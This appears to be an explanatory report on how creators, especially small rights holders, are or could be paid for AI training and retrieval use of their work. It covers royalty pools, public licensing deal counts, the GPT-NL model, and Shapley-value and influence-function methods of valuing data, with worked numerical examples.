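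An AI developer could avoid sampling, because it can search its entire training set and log every retrieval. But an administrator who tried to work out which works a model uses by inspecting a selection of its answers would still be sampling, and would almost never find a work that influences one answer in ten million.

### Money whose owner nobody can find

American streaming services report every play, but they don't always know who wrote the song. The Music Modernization Act of 2018 set up the Mechanical Licensing Collective to collect songwriters' and publishers' royalties for streams and downloads. In 2021 the services paid it about $424 million in royalties they had been unable to match to an owner.

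The law requires the collective to look for the owners and hold unclaimed money for at least three years. The collective can then distribute what remains to the copyright owners it has identified, in proportion to their market share. Publishers must pass at least half of what they receive to songwriters.

A publisher with 25% of the market that has registered all of its songs correctly would be entitled to 25% of whatever money remained unclaimed, even though probably none of the unmatched money is its own. If the full $424 million went unclaimed, that share would be $106 million. The songwriters who lose are those with missing or faulty records, and a writer without a publisher has nobody else to do the paperwork. The more money the collective matches first, the less this favours large owners.

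This rule favours large owners more directly than a payout minimum does. A minimum takes a small sum from each of many people, while unmatched royalties can include all the income from a popular song. Dividing leftover money by market share also gives the largest members a reason to let the search for owners fail. An AI fund could reduce the problem by sharing that money equally per work, as the Anthropic settlement does, or by spending it on the search.

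### Who pays for the administration

VG WORT's net running costs in 2025 were €12.1 million, about 9% of its domestic income, or €85 for each person or publisher it paid. It deducts the same percentage from every payment, so at 9% an author due €50 loses €4.50. Large recipients cover most of the cost of paying small ones. A flat charge of €85 would leave many small claimants with nothing. The American collective charges its running costs to the streaming services instead of deducting them from royalties.

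Machine-written junk is a risk for any pool that counts works, but it did not threaten the Anthropic settlement because the list of eligible works was closed. Books written after the settlement was announced could not qualify, since a work had to be registered before the download or within three months of publication. A permanent AI fund would be exposed to this risk because it would have to keep accepting new works, as VG WORT does. VG WORT's visit minimum and its cap on each author both limit what a cheat can take, but the minimum also excludes honest writers who have few readers.

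## What AI licensing deals have bought so far

AI developers have also bought data directly from its owners, without a shared pool or a published formula. In the deals made public so far, the sellers are mostly large news groups, stock image libraries, academic publishers and online platforms. Small owners take part mainly by contributing to someone else's catalogue, and their pay ranges from nothing to a few thousand dollars.

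### What the public lists count

*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) lists 73 deals dated from 2016 to 2025, compiled from public reports and company filings and checked against other people's lists. For each deal, it gives the buyer, the seller, the type of data, any published price, and whether the people who made the data get a share of the revenue.

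Of the 73 entries, 26 cover news, 16 cover images, 15 cover academic work and 14 cover user-generated content, such as forum posts. The other two cover audio and health data. OpenAI is the buyer in 24. Four entries are lawsuits, including the New York Times' case against OpenAI, and a few others are unconfirmed, so the number of actual sales is lower than 73.

Only 16 entries have a price. One is a price per book, and the other 15 add up to $677.3 million, less than half of the Anthropic settlement. This total uses the bottom of any reported range and mixes periods, counting one year of Reddit's $60 million-a-year deal with Google but all five years of News Corp's $250 million deal with OpenAI. Five sellers (News Corp, Shutterstock, the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, the health data company Tempus, and Reddit) account for 82% of the total.

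Six of the 73 deals mention sharing revenue with the suppliers of the data. In two of the six, the suppliers are news publishers. The other four promise money to individuals: photographers and artists on Adobe Stock, voice actors, musicians and HarperCollins authors.

A deal may include a revenue share even when none is recorded. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, found that 7 of 24 major deals paid the original creators. One of the seven, Le Monde's, gives journalists 25% of the revenue, but Jia and colleagues record no sharing for that newspaper. When contracts are confidential, outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a licence covers training or only search, how long it lasts, and whether contributors must reach a minimum before they are paid.

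Rob Kelly, who writes a newsletter on AI licensing, had logged 99 public deals by September 2026, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Of the 91 deals in his June breakdown, published in Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026), 48 involved news, 16 music or audio, and 12 images or video. OpenAI had 24 of the 91.

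Shutterstock, the most frequent seller in Kelly's June list, had only seven deals, while 36 deals involved publishers that Kelly grouped as "other". Kelly concludes that long-tail owners may have some bargaining power. But a seller with only one or two deals can be a very large company, such as Hearst or Condé Nast, which each appear once in Jia and colleagues' list.

The Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, told the court in the OpenAI case that a working market exists. Its list illustrating that market, *AI Licensing for Creative Works*, names dozens of text publishers but only two sellers under visual works, Getty Images and Shutterstock. The group had good reason to include any independent photographers or illustrators it knew to have public deals.

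All these lists probably overstate the share of large sellers, because small sales rarely lead to a press release or a company filing. A former Meta dealmaker told Kelly that there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one, which would mean roughly 5,000 to 10,000 of them, though this is one person's guess. Some private sales are very specialised. The data supplier Troveo told Kelly that an AI company had paid it for a database of dog barks.

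### Languages, regions and genres

Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their list leans towards large, American and English-language deals. Every news seller they name is based in North America or western Europe. Five are outside English-speaking countries: Axel Springer, Le Monde, Prisa, Schibsted and Agence France-Presse. Kelly's more recent list adds two Brazilian companies, Grupo Folha and Grupo UOL.

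Digital Content Next's *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* (2026) reports that local newspapers, regional broadcasters, ethnic and indigenous media, and publishers in languages other than English are still largely absent from licensing deals. Madhav Chinnappa, a media consultant who used to work at Google, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. OpenAI's deal with Prisa, which publishes El País, covers a lot of Spanish news but no Basque newspaper.

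Danish publishers tried to avoid this by negotiating together through a collective management organisation that represents almost the entire Danish news industry, including small titles. Joint negotiation can make small newspapers cheaper to license, but it can't make a developer accept that it owes them anything. So far, no Danish news organisation has a deal with OpenAI, and the collective sued the company in February 2026. The collective's chief executive told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI does not dispute having trained on Danish articles but will not pay for them.

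The deals also cover some kinds of writing and pictures more than others. News and academic work dominate the text deals, and the HarperCollins licence covers only non-fiction. Stock libraries, whose pictures reflect what advertisers and magazines want to buy, dominate the image deals. Shutterstock alone is the seller in 8 of the 16 image entries in Jia and colleagues' list.

Aggregators, which resell material from many publishers, reach more publishers. The Copyright Alliance lists licences that Dow Jones has obtained from about 4,000 publishers in more than 160 countries. These are for AI summaries in its Factiva news database, and they don't show that anyone trained a general-purpose model on the articles.

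Most large models have also learned from unlicensed web pages, so their training data isn't yet limited to the narrow set of sources that deals cover. Peukert (2025), in *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access*, warns that models trained mainly on professional and corporate sources would under-represent languages with little commercial content and communities that major media don't serve.

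### Why buyers prefer a few large sellers

Peukert argues that the fixed costs of negotiating, auditing and integrating each deal leave independent journalists, artists and forums out of negotiations even when their work is just as valuable for training.

Suppose each deal costs $20,000 in legal fees, and a developer thinks each work is worth twice its price. The developer's gain on each work then equals its price, so the deal is worthwhile only if the total price of the works is more than $20,000. The prices below are in the ranges that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report.

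| Material | Price | Smallest catalogue that covers the legal cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stock images | 3 cents each | 667,000 images |
| Independent music | $1 per track | 20,000 tracks |
| Unpublished video | $2.50 per minute | 133 hours |
| Books | $5,000 per title | 4 titles |

Almost no photographer has 667,000 pictures, but many film-makers have 133 hours of unused footage. The same legal cost therefore excludes nearly all individual photographers but far fewer individual film-makers. If the developer valued each work at only one and a half times its price, every minimum in the table would double.

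An agency could combine 1,000 photographers with 700 pictures each and easily pass the image minimum for a deal. Each photographer's pictures would then bring in $21 before the agency took its share, still less than a $50 payout minimum.

Large sellers can also more easily show that they own what they sell. A publisher with standard contracts can vouch for a million articles at once, whereas a buyer of scattered web pages would have to trace each author. Records are often poor even for data that researchers have already collected. Jia and colleagues cite an audit of more than 1,800 datasets that found over 70% lacked licence information and more than half of the listed licences contained errors.

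The quality of training data is hard to check before a sale. A buyer needs to see the data to judge it, but anyone who can see it can copy it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this the verification paradox. It favors well-known sellers, whose reputation can stand in for a full inspection.

A licence can also protect the developer from a lawsuit. Kelly suggests that OpenAI pays partly for this protection and partly for publishers' goodwill. News Corp can afford years of litigation, so its promise not to sue is worth far more than a blogger's, even if the blogger's text would teach the model more. The New York Times sued OpenAI and also signed a deal with Amazon reportedly worth $20–25 million a year, according to CJR.

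Reema Selhi said in evidence to a UK Parliament committee that many rights holders get nothing from AI deals because developers don't think they need permission. If that is a bigger obstacle than high transaction costs, cheaper contracts would help small owners very little unless courts or legislators also required developers to pay.

### A model trained only with permission

The research organisation TNO is building the Dutch model GPT-NL with the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, an IT cooperative for Dutch education and research. They are training it only on material they have clear permission to use: public-domain and openly licensed texts, government material, and copyrighted work licensed by its owners.

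GPT-NL's developers did not crawl the open web, although EU law lets them copy pages whose owners haven't opted out. They also left out Wikipedia, which anyone may reuse under an open licence. Their rule is therefore stricter than opt-in alone would require.

In July 2025, members of the news publishers' association NDP Nieuwsmedia agreed to supply archives from more than 30 national and regional titles. TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025) said this should double the amount of high-quality Dutch text available for training. By dealing with an association, TNO got regional as well as national newspapers without negotiating with each one separately.

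The publishers get no money upfront, so they would earn nothing if nobody licensed the model. They share 50% of GPT-NL's licence revenue under a formula based on use, which makes the arrangement a small pro-rata pool. If GPT-NL earned €1 million in licence fees, the publishers would share €500,000, or about €16,700 each if it were split into 30 equal shares. Wolters Kluwer reports that the Dutch authors' union has said publicly that it remains unclear whether and how the journalists who wrote the articles will be paid.

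Early test results make large revenues look unlikely. Edwin Rijgersberg, who led the forensic institute's part of the project until September 2025, compared GPT-NL with GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and Mistral Small 3.2 on four Dutch-language tests. On each test, at least two of those models beat GPT-NL, although none of them was built specifically for Dutch. On factual knowledge, GPT-NL did barely better than random guessing.

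Wolters Kluwer added a comparison with Apertus, a Swiss model whose developers trained it on the open web but removed pages whose owners had opted out. The 8-billion-parameter version is smaller than GPT-NL but beat it on all four tests, which covered factual knowledge, summarising, reading comprehension and grammar. It scored 41.46 on factual knowledge, where guessing scores about 0 and a perfect result is 100.

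Paul Keller, who wrote the Wolters Kluwer posts and favours a levy, blames GPT-NL's restrictive choice of data. The comparison with Apertus can't prove this, because Apertus was trained on more data and a different mix of it, and the two models differ in other ways. GPT-NL was also scored before its final tuning. The lack of Wikipedia in its training data could explain part of its weakness on facts, and licensing more newspapers would not fix that.

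The project's own account is more favourable. According to Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live*, the team says GPT-NL beats older models such as GPT-3 at summarising, and customers have begun trials of three to six months. GPT-NL's founder, Selmar Smit, told IO+ that a model built this way performs slightly worse, but he expects large organisations to close the gap by tuning it for their own tasks.

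Among small Dutch rights holders, regional newspapers joined through their association, but bloggers and other independent writers on the open web had no comparable way to join. Their work was left out, along with much of the variety in subject and style that the web would have added.

### What individuals have been paid

Stock image platforms give individual contributors the easiest way into the market, because they have already uploaded their work and agreed to terms. Shutterstock's Contributor Fund splits a share of the company's data revenue among contributors according to how much of each person's content buyers receive. Adobe pays a bonus to contributors whose images were used to train its Firefly image generator, based on how many approved images they have and how often customers license them. Canva, a design platform, announced in 2023 that it would spend $200 million over three years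 on content and AI royalties for creators who agree to let their work be used for AI training.

These funds use different formulas to divide their money. A photographer with 5,000 rarely bought pictures would earn more under Shutterstock's formula than under one that also counts sales. Neither formula pays more for a picture that shows something no other picture shows.

Little public data exists on what one contributor receives, but prices elsewhere suggest the sums are small. Freepik, another image library, sold access to about 200 million images for around $6 million, or 3 cents each. If a platform passed on a third of that, a contributor with 500 images would earn $5. Most licences are non-exclusive, so the platform could license the same images again, and eight such deals would earn the contributor $40.

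Reported prices for other kinds of work vary enormously:

| Who is paid | Reported price | Example |
|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins author | $5,000 per title, split equally with the publisher | $2,500 for one book |
| Independent musician | €0.30–2 per track | €3–20 for ten tracks |
| Video maker | $1–4 per minute of unpublished footage | $1,200–4,800 for 20 hours |
| Stock photographer | 2–4 cents per image, before the platform's share | $10–20 for 500 images |

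The HarperCollins and video payments are large enough that a $50 minimum would rarely matter. For most musicians and photographers at these prices, it would determine whether they were paid at all.

Owners can also join a collective licence. Copyright Alliance's *Organizations That Offer AI Licenses for Creative Works* lists ten bodies that license many owners' work together, including the music societies GEMA (Germany) and STIM (Sweden), and Created by Humans, which licenses text. News/Media Alliance's *AI Licensing 101 Handout* (2025) calls such licences a cost-efficient option for publishers. News/Media Alliance negotiates some of these licences itself, so it has an interest in promoting them.

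In Britain, the planned collective licence for AI training would divide fees among members of an authors' society and a publishers' society under the societies' existing rules. Any payout minimums in those rules would also apply to the AI fees. The National Law Review reported in 2025 that the bodies involved were still negotiating the rates, so nobody could calculate a typical payment.

Access to AI licensing deals is widening in book and journal publishing. In October 2024, The Scholarly Kitchen found that these deals had so far been unavailable to small and medium-sized academic publishers. STM's *UK Publishers Association publishes comprehensive account of AI content licensing* reports that the number of publishers active in AI licensing should almost double in 2026. That figure doesn't show how many of the newcomers will be small or how much they will earn.

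### From training fees to payment for use

In 2024, the vast majority of announced deals included training. By September 2026, Kelly estimated that training was the main emphasis in only 40–50% of deals. The rest of the market has moved towards retrieval, where developers pay to access current pages or use them in answers.

Large agreements may also be harder to get. Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, quotes a publishing executive who said talks with AI companies had nearly stopped. But Kelly's count of public deals still rose by eight between June and September.

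Payment for retrieval began with charges per crawl, where a site sets a price and a visiting bot either pays it or leaves. TollBit, one of the first companies to offer this, says more than 7,000 publisher sites have installed its technology. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large part of the web, offered something similar but switched in July 2026 to paying publishers only when their content contributes to an answer. Its system is still in beta. Google and Microsoft are testing similar payment models, and the Associated Press has joined Microsoft's marketplace, according to Digiday's *Media Briefing*.

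Switching from paying for crawls to paying for use in answers changes how the money is divided and leaves most pages unpaid. Pachal cites a study of more than 548,000 pages, which found that only about 15% of the pages ChatGPT retrieves appear in its final answers.

Suppose AI products retrieve 10,000 pages a month from a local news site. Exa, a company that crawls the web and resells the text, charges $1 per 1,000 pages. If the site earned that price for every retrieval, it would make $10 a month and reach a $50 payout minimum in five months. If it earned that price only for the 15% of retrieved pages used in answers, it would make $1.50 a month and take almost three years to reach the minimum. The price per used page would have to be nearly seven times as high for the site to make the same $10 a month.

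A page can also influence an answer without being cited. Another study that Pachal cites, covering 1.4 million prompts, found that ChatGPT relies heavily on Reddit for background on topics but rarely credits it. A distribution key based on visible citations would pay nothing for that contribution.

Payment for use should suit small publishers best when nobody else has the information. In *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, Pachal (2026) reports the media analyst Brian Morrissey's argument that an AI product needs only one good enchilada recipe, so competition pushes the price of recipes towards zero. A local reporter who was the only one at a council meeting has no such competitors, although few people may ever ask about the meeting.

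So far there is more evidence that small publishers are signing up than that they are being paid. ProRata, which supplies AI search tools to publishers' websites, has agreements covering almost 1,500 publications. It promises them half its revenue, split according to how much each contributed to an answer. As far as Kelly knew in September, ProRata hadn't paid them yet. The RSL Collective has about 1,500 media members, but its licence was not yet active when the Reuters Institute reported on it.

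Digital Content Next adds that smaller organisations often lack the staff or money to take part in marketplace trials. Kelly thinks mid-sized publishers are in the hardest position. They don't have lawyers, as big publishers do, and they have little to gain from being mentioned in AI products, which is mainly what small publishers want.

Much of the money for retrieval goes to companies that collect other people's pages. Pachal cites an estimate of about $1 billion for the market served by data brokers such as Exa, Tavily and Parallel, and says very little of it reaches the newsrooms that produced the material. Parallel has introduced payments to publishers based on Shapley values. The accuracy of this approach depends on how well a page's contribution can be measured.

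### Fees that stop at the rights holder

Even when an AI developer pays for a license, the company it signed with may keep all the money. Elena Izyumenko, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, argues that European policy wrongly treats licensing fees as protection for creators. Rijo (2026) explains her reasoning in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*.

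An international human rights covenant protects authors' moral and material interests in their work. Copyright is a separate right that creators often sign away, so a stronger right to charge developers may benefit publishers, labels and studios without raising creators' pay. Izyumenko also examines a general levy for culture and a legal right for each creator to receive a small payment, and finds weaknesses in both.

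Jia and colleagues report that Reddit had data licences worth $203 million by early 2024 and paid nothing to the volunteers who wrote the posts. Users had already accepted terms that let the company license their writing. CREATe's *Copyright and AI* (2025) found that income from AI deals does not translate transparently into royalties for creators. Leidig and Hyde's *AI firms are paying millions for journalism* reports that many experts worry that freelancers and small publications may struggle to stay in business even as large publishers sign these deals.

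Le Monde's journalists get their 25% because their unions had the power to demand it, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas. HarperCollins authors get half of a price set for each book. So large rights holders, such as these publishers, don't always keep the whole fee. But a freelance writer who has signed away all rights has neither a union agreement nor a separate price.

Developers can also buy varied material from very few platforms, while almost everyone who wrote it goes unpaid. Through a licence with one company, Reddit, Google gets posts by millions of people on subjects from beekeeping to tax law.

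## What data valuation experiments say about small contributors

Under AI licences that pay by volume, an owner with five unusual pictures earns a tenth as much as one with fifty ordinary ones. Payments based on data valuation would instead depend on how much each owner's data improves a model or contributes to its answers. In theory, this helps small owners whose data is unlike anyone else's. So far, though, researchers have mostly managed to value large sources, and their estimates for small ones are often too noisy to base payments on.

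### Three ways to divide the same money

Suppose a pool has $90 to divide among three owners whose documents trained a model. Publisher A supplied 100 documents. B supplied 5 on a subject nobody else covers. C supplied 45 that overlap with A's. The table shows how many questions on a 100-question test the model answers correctly after training on each combination of their documents.

| Training data | Correct answers |
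|---|---|
| A only | 80 |
| B only | 10 |
| C only | 60 |
| A and B | 90 |
| A and C | 80 |
| B and C | 70 |
| All three | 90 |

An owner's leave-one-out value is the drop in the score when the developer trains on everything except that owner's data. Without A the score falls from 90 to 70, so A is worth 20. B is worth 10, and C is worth nothing because A's documents cover the same material. These values add up to 30, so $60 of the pool would be left over unless the administrator scaled them up.

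The Shapley value accounts for overlap by averaging what an owner adds when they join, across every possible order in which the owners could join one at a time.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| C, A, B | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| C, B, A | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| Average | 50 | 10 | 30 |

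C now earns 30, because it arrives before A in half of the orders. For any number of owners, n, the formula for owner i is:

value of i = sum over groups S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

S ranges over every group of owners that excludes i, |S| is the number of owners in the group, and v is the model's score. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

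*Data Shapley* (2019) brought this measure into machine learning. The paper proves that, apart from a scaling constant, no other measure meets three conditions: data that never changes the score has no value, interchangeable sources have equal value, and a source's value on combined tests is the sum of its values on each test. A source can be one example or a whole collection, so a publisher's archive can count as a single contributor.

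The three rules pay very different amounts for the same documents:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| By number of documents | $60 | $3 | $27 |
| Shapley value | $50 | $10 | $30 |
| Leave-one-out, unscaled | $20 | $10 | $0 |

A $5 minimum would exclude B only if the pool paid by volume. B gains from valuation because its documents are different, but many small collections don't have that advantage. If C had supplied 5 documents that A also had, and these were worth 5 correct answers on their own, C would receive $2.50 under the Shapley value and about $4.10 under payment by volume.

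### Estimating value without retraining

Researchers estimate leave-one-out and Shapley values because computing them exactly takes many training runs. Leave-one-out requires one extra run per owner, while Shapley requires a run for every combination of owners, or about a million runs for 20 owners.

An influence function estimates leave-one-out value from a single trained model. Training ends with weights at which the model's average error is close to a minimum, and removing one example would move that minimum slightly. Calculus gives an approximation of how far the weights would move and what this would do to the error on a test question:

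rise in test error ≈ (1 ÷ n) × g(test) · H⁻¹ g(example)

In this formula, n is the number of training examples. Each g is a gradient, a list of how quickly the error on one item changes as each weight changes. H, the Hessian, describes how the average error curves around the minimum. A large model has billions of weights, so H is far too big to compute exactly, and practical methods approximate it as well.

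Vincent, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"*, checked these estimates by removing examples and retraining. They took a random sample of 100 examples for each of ten classification tasks. The correlation between the estimated and real effects averaged 0.93 for logistic regression, a simple statistical model, but was only 0.24 for a neural network that classified pictures of clothing. For the 50 most influential examples in the neural network's data, the correlation rose to 0.79. For this network, the method was therefore much better at measuring the most influential data than ordinary data, and most claims near a payment minimum would involve ordinary data.

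*Sharing the Winnings of AI with Data Dividends* (Vincent and Hecht, 2023) describes research at Anthropic that applied influence functions to language models. A few passages of training text accounted for much of the total influence, but the model had learned the behaviours the researchers examined from many examples rather than from one or a handful. Dividing a fee among so many contributors would leave most of them with very little.

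Later methods need less computation. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) divides them into those that efficiently approximate the older measures and those that compute scores without any training. One approximation compresses the gradients before comparing them. Chaimanowong notes, however, that researchers still dispute whether influence functions are valid for large generative models.

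Developers can also estimate Shapley values during training. At each step, they estimate how much each example in use reduced the error on a chosen test text, then add up these amounts over the whole run. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) tested this on GPT-2, an early language model, using the Pile, a large public text collection. When the test text was a complete rewrite of a training text, the original still ranked very high among the contributors. Influence functions ranked it somewhat lower, perhaps because leave-one-out estimates are noisy.

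That result could help little-known writers whose work a model never reproduces word for word. But a developer has to set up this kind of measurement before training starts, so it can't determine what anyone is owed for an existing model.

### An experiment with copyright owners

In *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024), Wang, Deng and colleagues designed a royalty based on the Shapley value. They measure a model's value by how likely it is to produce the text or picture the customer received. They train versions of the model on different combinations of owners' data, compute each owner's Shapley value for that output, and divide the fee in proportion to those values. Owners with negative values get nothing.

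The image experiments used four painters (Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt) as the owners, and then four brands with well-known logos. The method paid the most to the owner whose work the output resembled. When a prompt asked for a mixture of styles, the method credited the artists whose styles the model had combined.

When a picture was unrelated to any of the four owners' work, the method divided the money almost evenly among them. A small owner might welcome that, but it also gives every owner a reason to register twice. If the split stayed even among five accounts, an owner with two of them would get 40% instead of 25%.

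Wang and colleagues expect the system to work best with a few owners, each large enough to affect the model noticeably. They say a very small source would receive a minimal and possibly noisy share. To reduce computation, they suggest valuing a small fraction of the model's outputs and scaling up the result. That would expose rarely used works to the same sampling risk that authors face when a collecting society surveys only some libraries.

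### Rare data and the choice of test

The text part of the same study comes closest to comparing specialised data with general data. Wang and colleagues first trained a small language model on general web pages, then added combinations of five sources: two collections of medical papers, Wikipedia, GitHub code, and EuroParl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings.

For an English medical abstract, the two medical collections had the highest values and Wikipedia had a small positive one. EuroParl had a negative value, so it would have earned nothing. For mathematical text, only Wikipedia had a clearly positive value, and even the medical collections scored very low or below zero.

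EuroParl may still be useful data, since a test in Danish or Greek might have ranked it first. The study also didn't vary how rare each kind of data was, so it can't show how much more a model gains from the only source on a subject than from one of many.

B's value in the earlier example also depends on the test. B is worth 10 because ten of the hundred questions concern its niche. If only one question did, B's value would fall to 1, less than the $3 it would receive for the volume of its documents. A pool meant to reward rare knowledge would need a test with enough questions about it.

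Wang and colleagues value training data against what customers actually generate, so they don't have to choose a test. This ties payment to demand, which gives valuation some of the effects of a popularity key. However, an owner whose material is popular but easy to replace would earn less than under a simple count of uses.

### Music tracing is too noisy for royalties

According to *Computational Copyright* (2023), the main technical obstacle to paying royalties on AI music is working out which recordings contributed to a generated song. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how well current methods do this in *What's a Credit Worth?*

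Researchers trained a music generator on 475 tracks from 22 artists, then retrained it 22 times, leaving out a different artist's catalogue each time. For 200 generated clips, they measured how much worse the model became at producing each clip without each catalogue. Removing a catalogue made the model worse at producing a clip in 97.6% of cases, so the artists' work did contribute to the clips. They then tested whether two tracing methods could estimate those contributions without retraining.

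Both methods did badly. One gave scores that tended to move in the wrong direction for 6 of the 22 artists, and the other did so for 3. They ranked the artists about equally well, but their typical scores differed by a factor of roughly a thousand. An administrator who used the scores to set payments would have paid very different amounts depending on the method.

Zhang and colleagues use this accuracy to choose a form of contract. Each creator gets a fixed fee plus a royalty on the revenue that the tracing method credits to their catalogue. The recommended royalty rate is:

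royalty rate = informativeness ÷ risk aversion

Informativeness runs from 0, when the scores are unrelated to a catalogue's contribution, to 1, when they track it perfectly. It equals r ÷ (1 + r), where r is the ratio of signal to noise. Risk aversion measures how strongly the creator prefers a steady income. If risk aversion is 2, the median artist's r of about 0.05 gives a rate of 2.4%, while an r of 1 would give 25%.

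At most one of the 22 artists had a catalogue that the methods could trace well enough for royalties to beat a fixed fee. In a second experiment, which used written melodies and harmonies by 100 artists, none did. Current methods delivered about 10% of the benefit of perfect tracing, and reaching half of that benefit would require a signal-to-noise ratio 25 to 40 times as high.

Small catalogues are at a particular disadvantage because removing one changes the model less, which makes its effect harder to detect. The audio experiment tested no catalogue smaller than ten tracks. Size is not the only factor, though. The only catalogue to qualify for royalties under any setting contained 31 classical tracks, and it qualified with just one of the two methods, while the other gave it scores with the wrong sign.

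A fixed fee protects a musician from these errors, but it may be low. In the model, a single platform offers each creator only what they could earn by refusing. The platform would offer very little to an obscure musician with nowhere else to sell, who would again face the cost of negotiating a small deal.

The problem gets worse as contributions shrink. Suppose a model's test score varies by half a point between otherwise identical training runs, and an owner's data truly adds a hundredth of a point. Comparing one run with the data to one without it would give a negative value about half the time. If negative values earn nothing, the owner would be paid nothing half the time and, on average, 57 times the right amount the other half. The developer would need to average about 5,000 such comparisons just to make the typical error as small as the contribution.

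### Paying for the sources behind an answer

Valuation takes less computation when an AI product retrieves pages to answer a question, because the developer can remove a page and ask again without retraining the model. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (Harris, Prasad and Trockman, 2026) studies this case using the least core, another way to divide jointly produced value.

A division belongs to the core if every group of contributors gets at least what the group could have produced alone. Often no such division exists. In the earlier example, A alone could produce 80 and C alone 60, but the total to share is only 90. The least core makes the largest shortfall of any group as small as possible. Here A gets $50, B $10 and C $30, the same as under the Shapley value, which leaves A and C each $30 short.

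The two rules can also divide the money differently. Suppose a product could answer a question from one full article or by combining two short posts. The Shapley value gives the article two-thirds of the money and each post a sixth. The least core gives half to the article and half to the two posts together, which is better for the small contributors as a pair. But it also allows divisions in which one post gets that whole half and the other gets nothing. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) points out that the least core can contain many divisions, so a pool also needs a rule for picking one. Harris and colleagues pick the most even, which would give each post a quarter.

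Each question in the experiments came with 32 documents. Some were labeled as sufficient to answer the question alone, some offered partial evidence, and others were irrelevant. The experiments compared random sampling of document groups with a faster method, in which a language model suggests groups that might be underpaid.

| Method | Calls to the language model | Irrelevant documents paid | Sufficient documents left unpaid |
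|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Up to 8,192 | 72% | 3.6% |
| Suggestions from a language model | 64–145 (median) | At most 2% | Up to 47% |

The method that needs less computation could therefore leave nearly half of the most useful documents unpaid, even without a formal minimum. However, the labels in one of the two datasets were unreliable. Only 64% of the documents labeled sufficient led to the right answer when the model used them alone, so some of the unpaid ones may have deserved nothing. Choosing the most even division left fewer useful documents unpaid but sent more money to irrelevant ones.

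Other work on the least core is more encouraging, though it concerns simpler tasks. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (2026) ranked training examples by value, removed up to 35% of them, and retrained a classifier. In nearly all comparisons, a new version of the least core was better than the Shapley value at telling helpful examples from unhelpful ones. *Toward a Sustainable Federated Learning Ecosystem* (Ni, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the least core to organisations that train a shared model without pooling their data. In tests on detecting network intrusions, the least core identified the contributors that mattered most.

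Parallel uses data valuation to pay publishers. Its Index platform, launched in May 2026, estimates the Shapley value of each source an AI agent uses in a task. Parallel (2026) says that content earns more if it is hard to replace or if agents use it in high-value work, and that the system benefits both large and small publishers. The calculation covers only what an agent retrieves, not what a model learned in training.

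The launch partners included The Atlantic, the data company PitchBook and three independent newsletters. Any site owner could see how Parallel's agents used their pages, but at launch they couldn't yet sign themselves up to be paid. Fortune (2026), itself a member, reports that the system would at first cover only agents using Parallel's own tools. Neither company gave payment figures, so it's unclear whether a typical small site would earn enough to reach a payout minimum.

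### Copies, split accounts and weak contributors

Valuation rules also create new ways to cheat. In the A, B, C example, if A registers a second account containing a copy of its 100 documents, A's total payment under the Shapley value rises from $50 to $60, and C's falls from $30 to $20. Leave-one-out would prevent this because each of A's accounts would be worth nothing while the other remained.

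But if A copies B's five documents, B would be worth nothing under leave-one-out, because the model could learn the same facts from A. The Shapley value would divide B's $10 evenly between them. If another site copied the documents too, B would get $3.33 and fall below the $5 minimum. A small owner with unique material therefore depends on the administrator being able to identify the original source.

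Owners can also pad their collections with public-domain or AI-generated pictures. Wang and colleagues assume owners are honest and leave detecting padding to later work.

Some designs are meant to keep out weak contributors. Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *AME*, divide the value of AI-made pictures among the people who supplied the training images, the base model, the fine-tuning work and the prompt. Their similarity score gives some credit even to an unrelated image, so if a contributor scores below 0.5 out of 1 on their own, they count that contributor's additions to small groups at about 1% of the normal weight. They set this cut-off by comparing the results with people's judgements.

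The correction acts as a minimum inside the valuation. In the earlier example, with test scores as fractions of 100, it would reduce B's value from 10 to about 0.1, even though B's documents reliably add ten correct answers. The method also relies on each stage having no more than about ten participants, so it is far from able to handle a pool of a million members.

### How a score becomes a payment

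Even if the value of each person's data were known perfectly, what they receive would still depend on how that value is converted into money. Vincent and colleagues simulated data dividends, which are payments to people whose data trained an AI system, on their ten tasks. They converted the same estimated values into money in several ways.

The two simplest ways to convert data values into payments can give very different shares. Suppose four people's data has values of −100, 0, 1 and 2. Adding 100 to every value removes the negatives and gives the last three people about a third of the pool each. Changing negative values to zero, as Wang and colleagues do, gives the first two people nothing and the last person twice as much as the third.

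Vincent and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone receives the same amount and 100 when one person receives everything. For tasks with one record per person, adding a constant to every value made payments nearly equal. Setting negative values to zero, or paying for harmful data as if it were equally helpful, raised the index to around 80 in some cases, compared with 39.1 for incomes in the United States. In one simulation with an average payment of $1, a small group received $25–50 each.

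The more unequal conversions also created gaps between groups. On a dataset used to predict income, paying for harmful data as if it were helpful gave the median man 2.5 times as much as the median woman. On a German credit dataset, people under 40 received 1.5 times as much as older people. These differences came from the records' estimated effects on a classifier, not from one group supplying more records.

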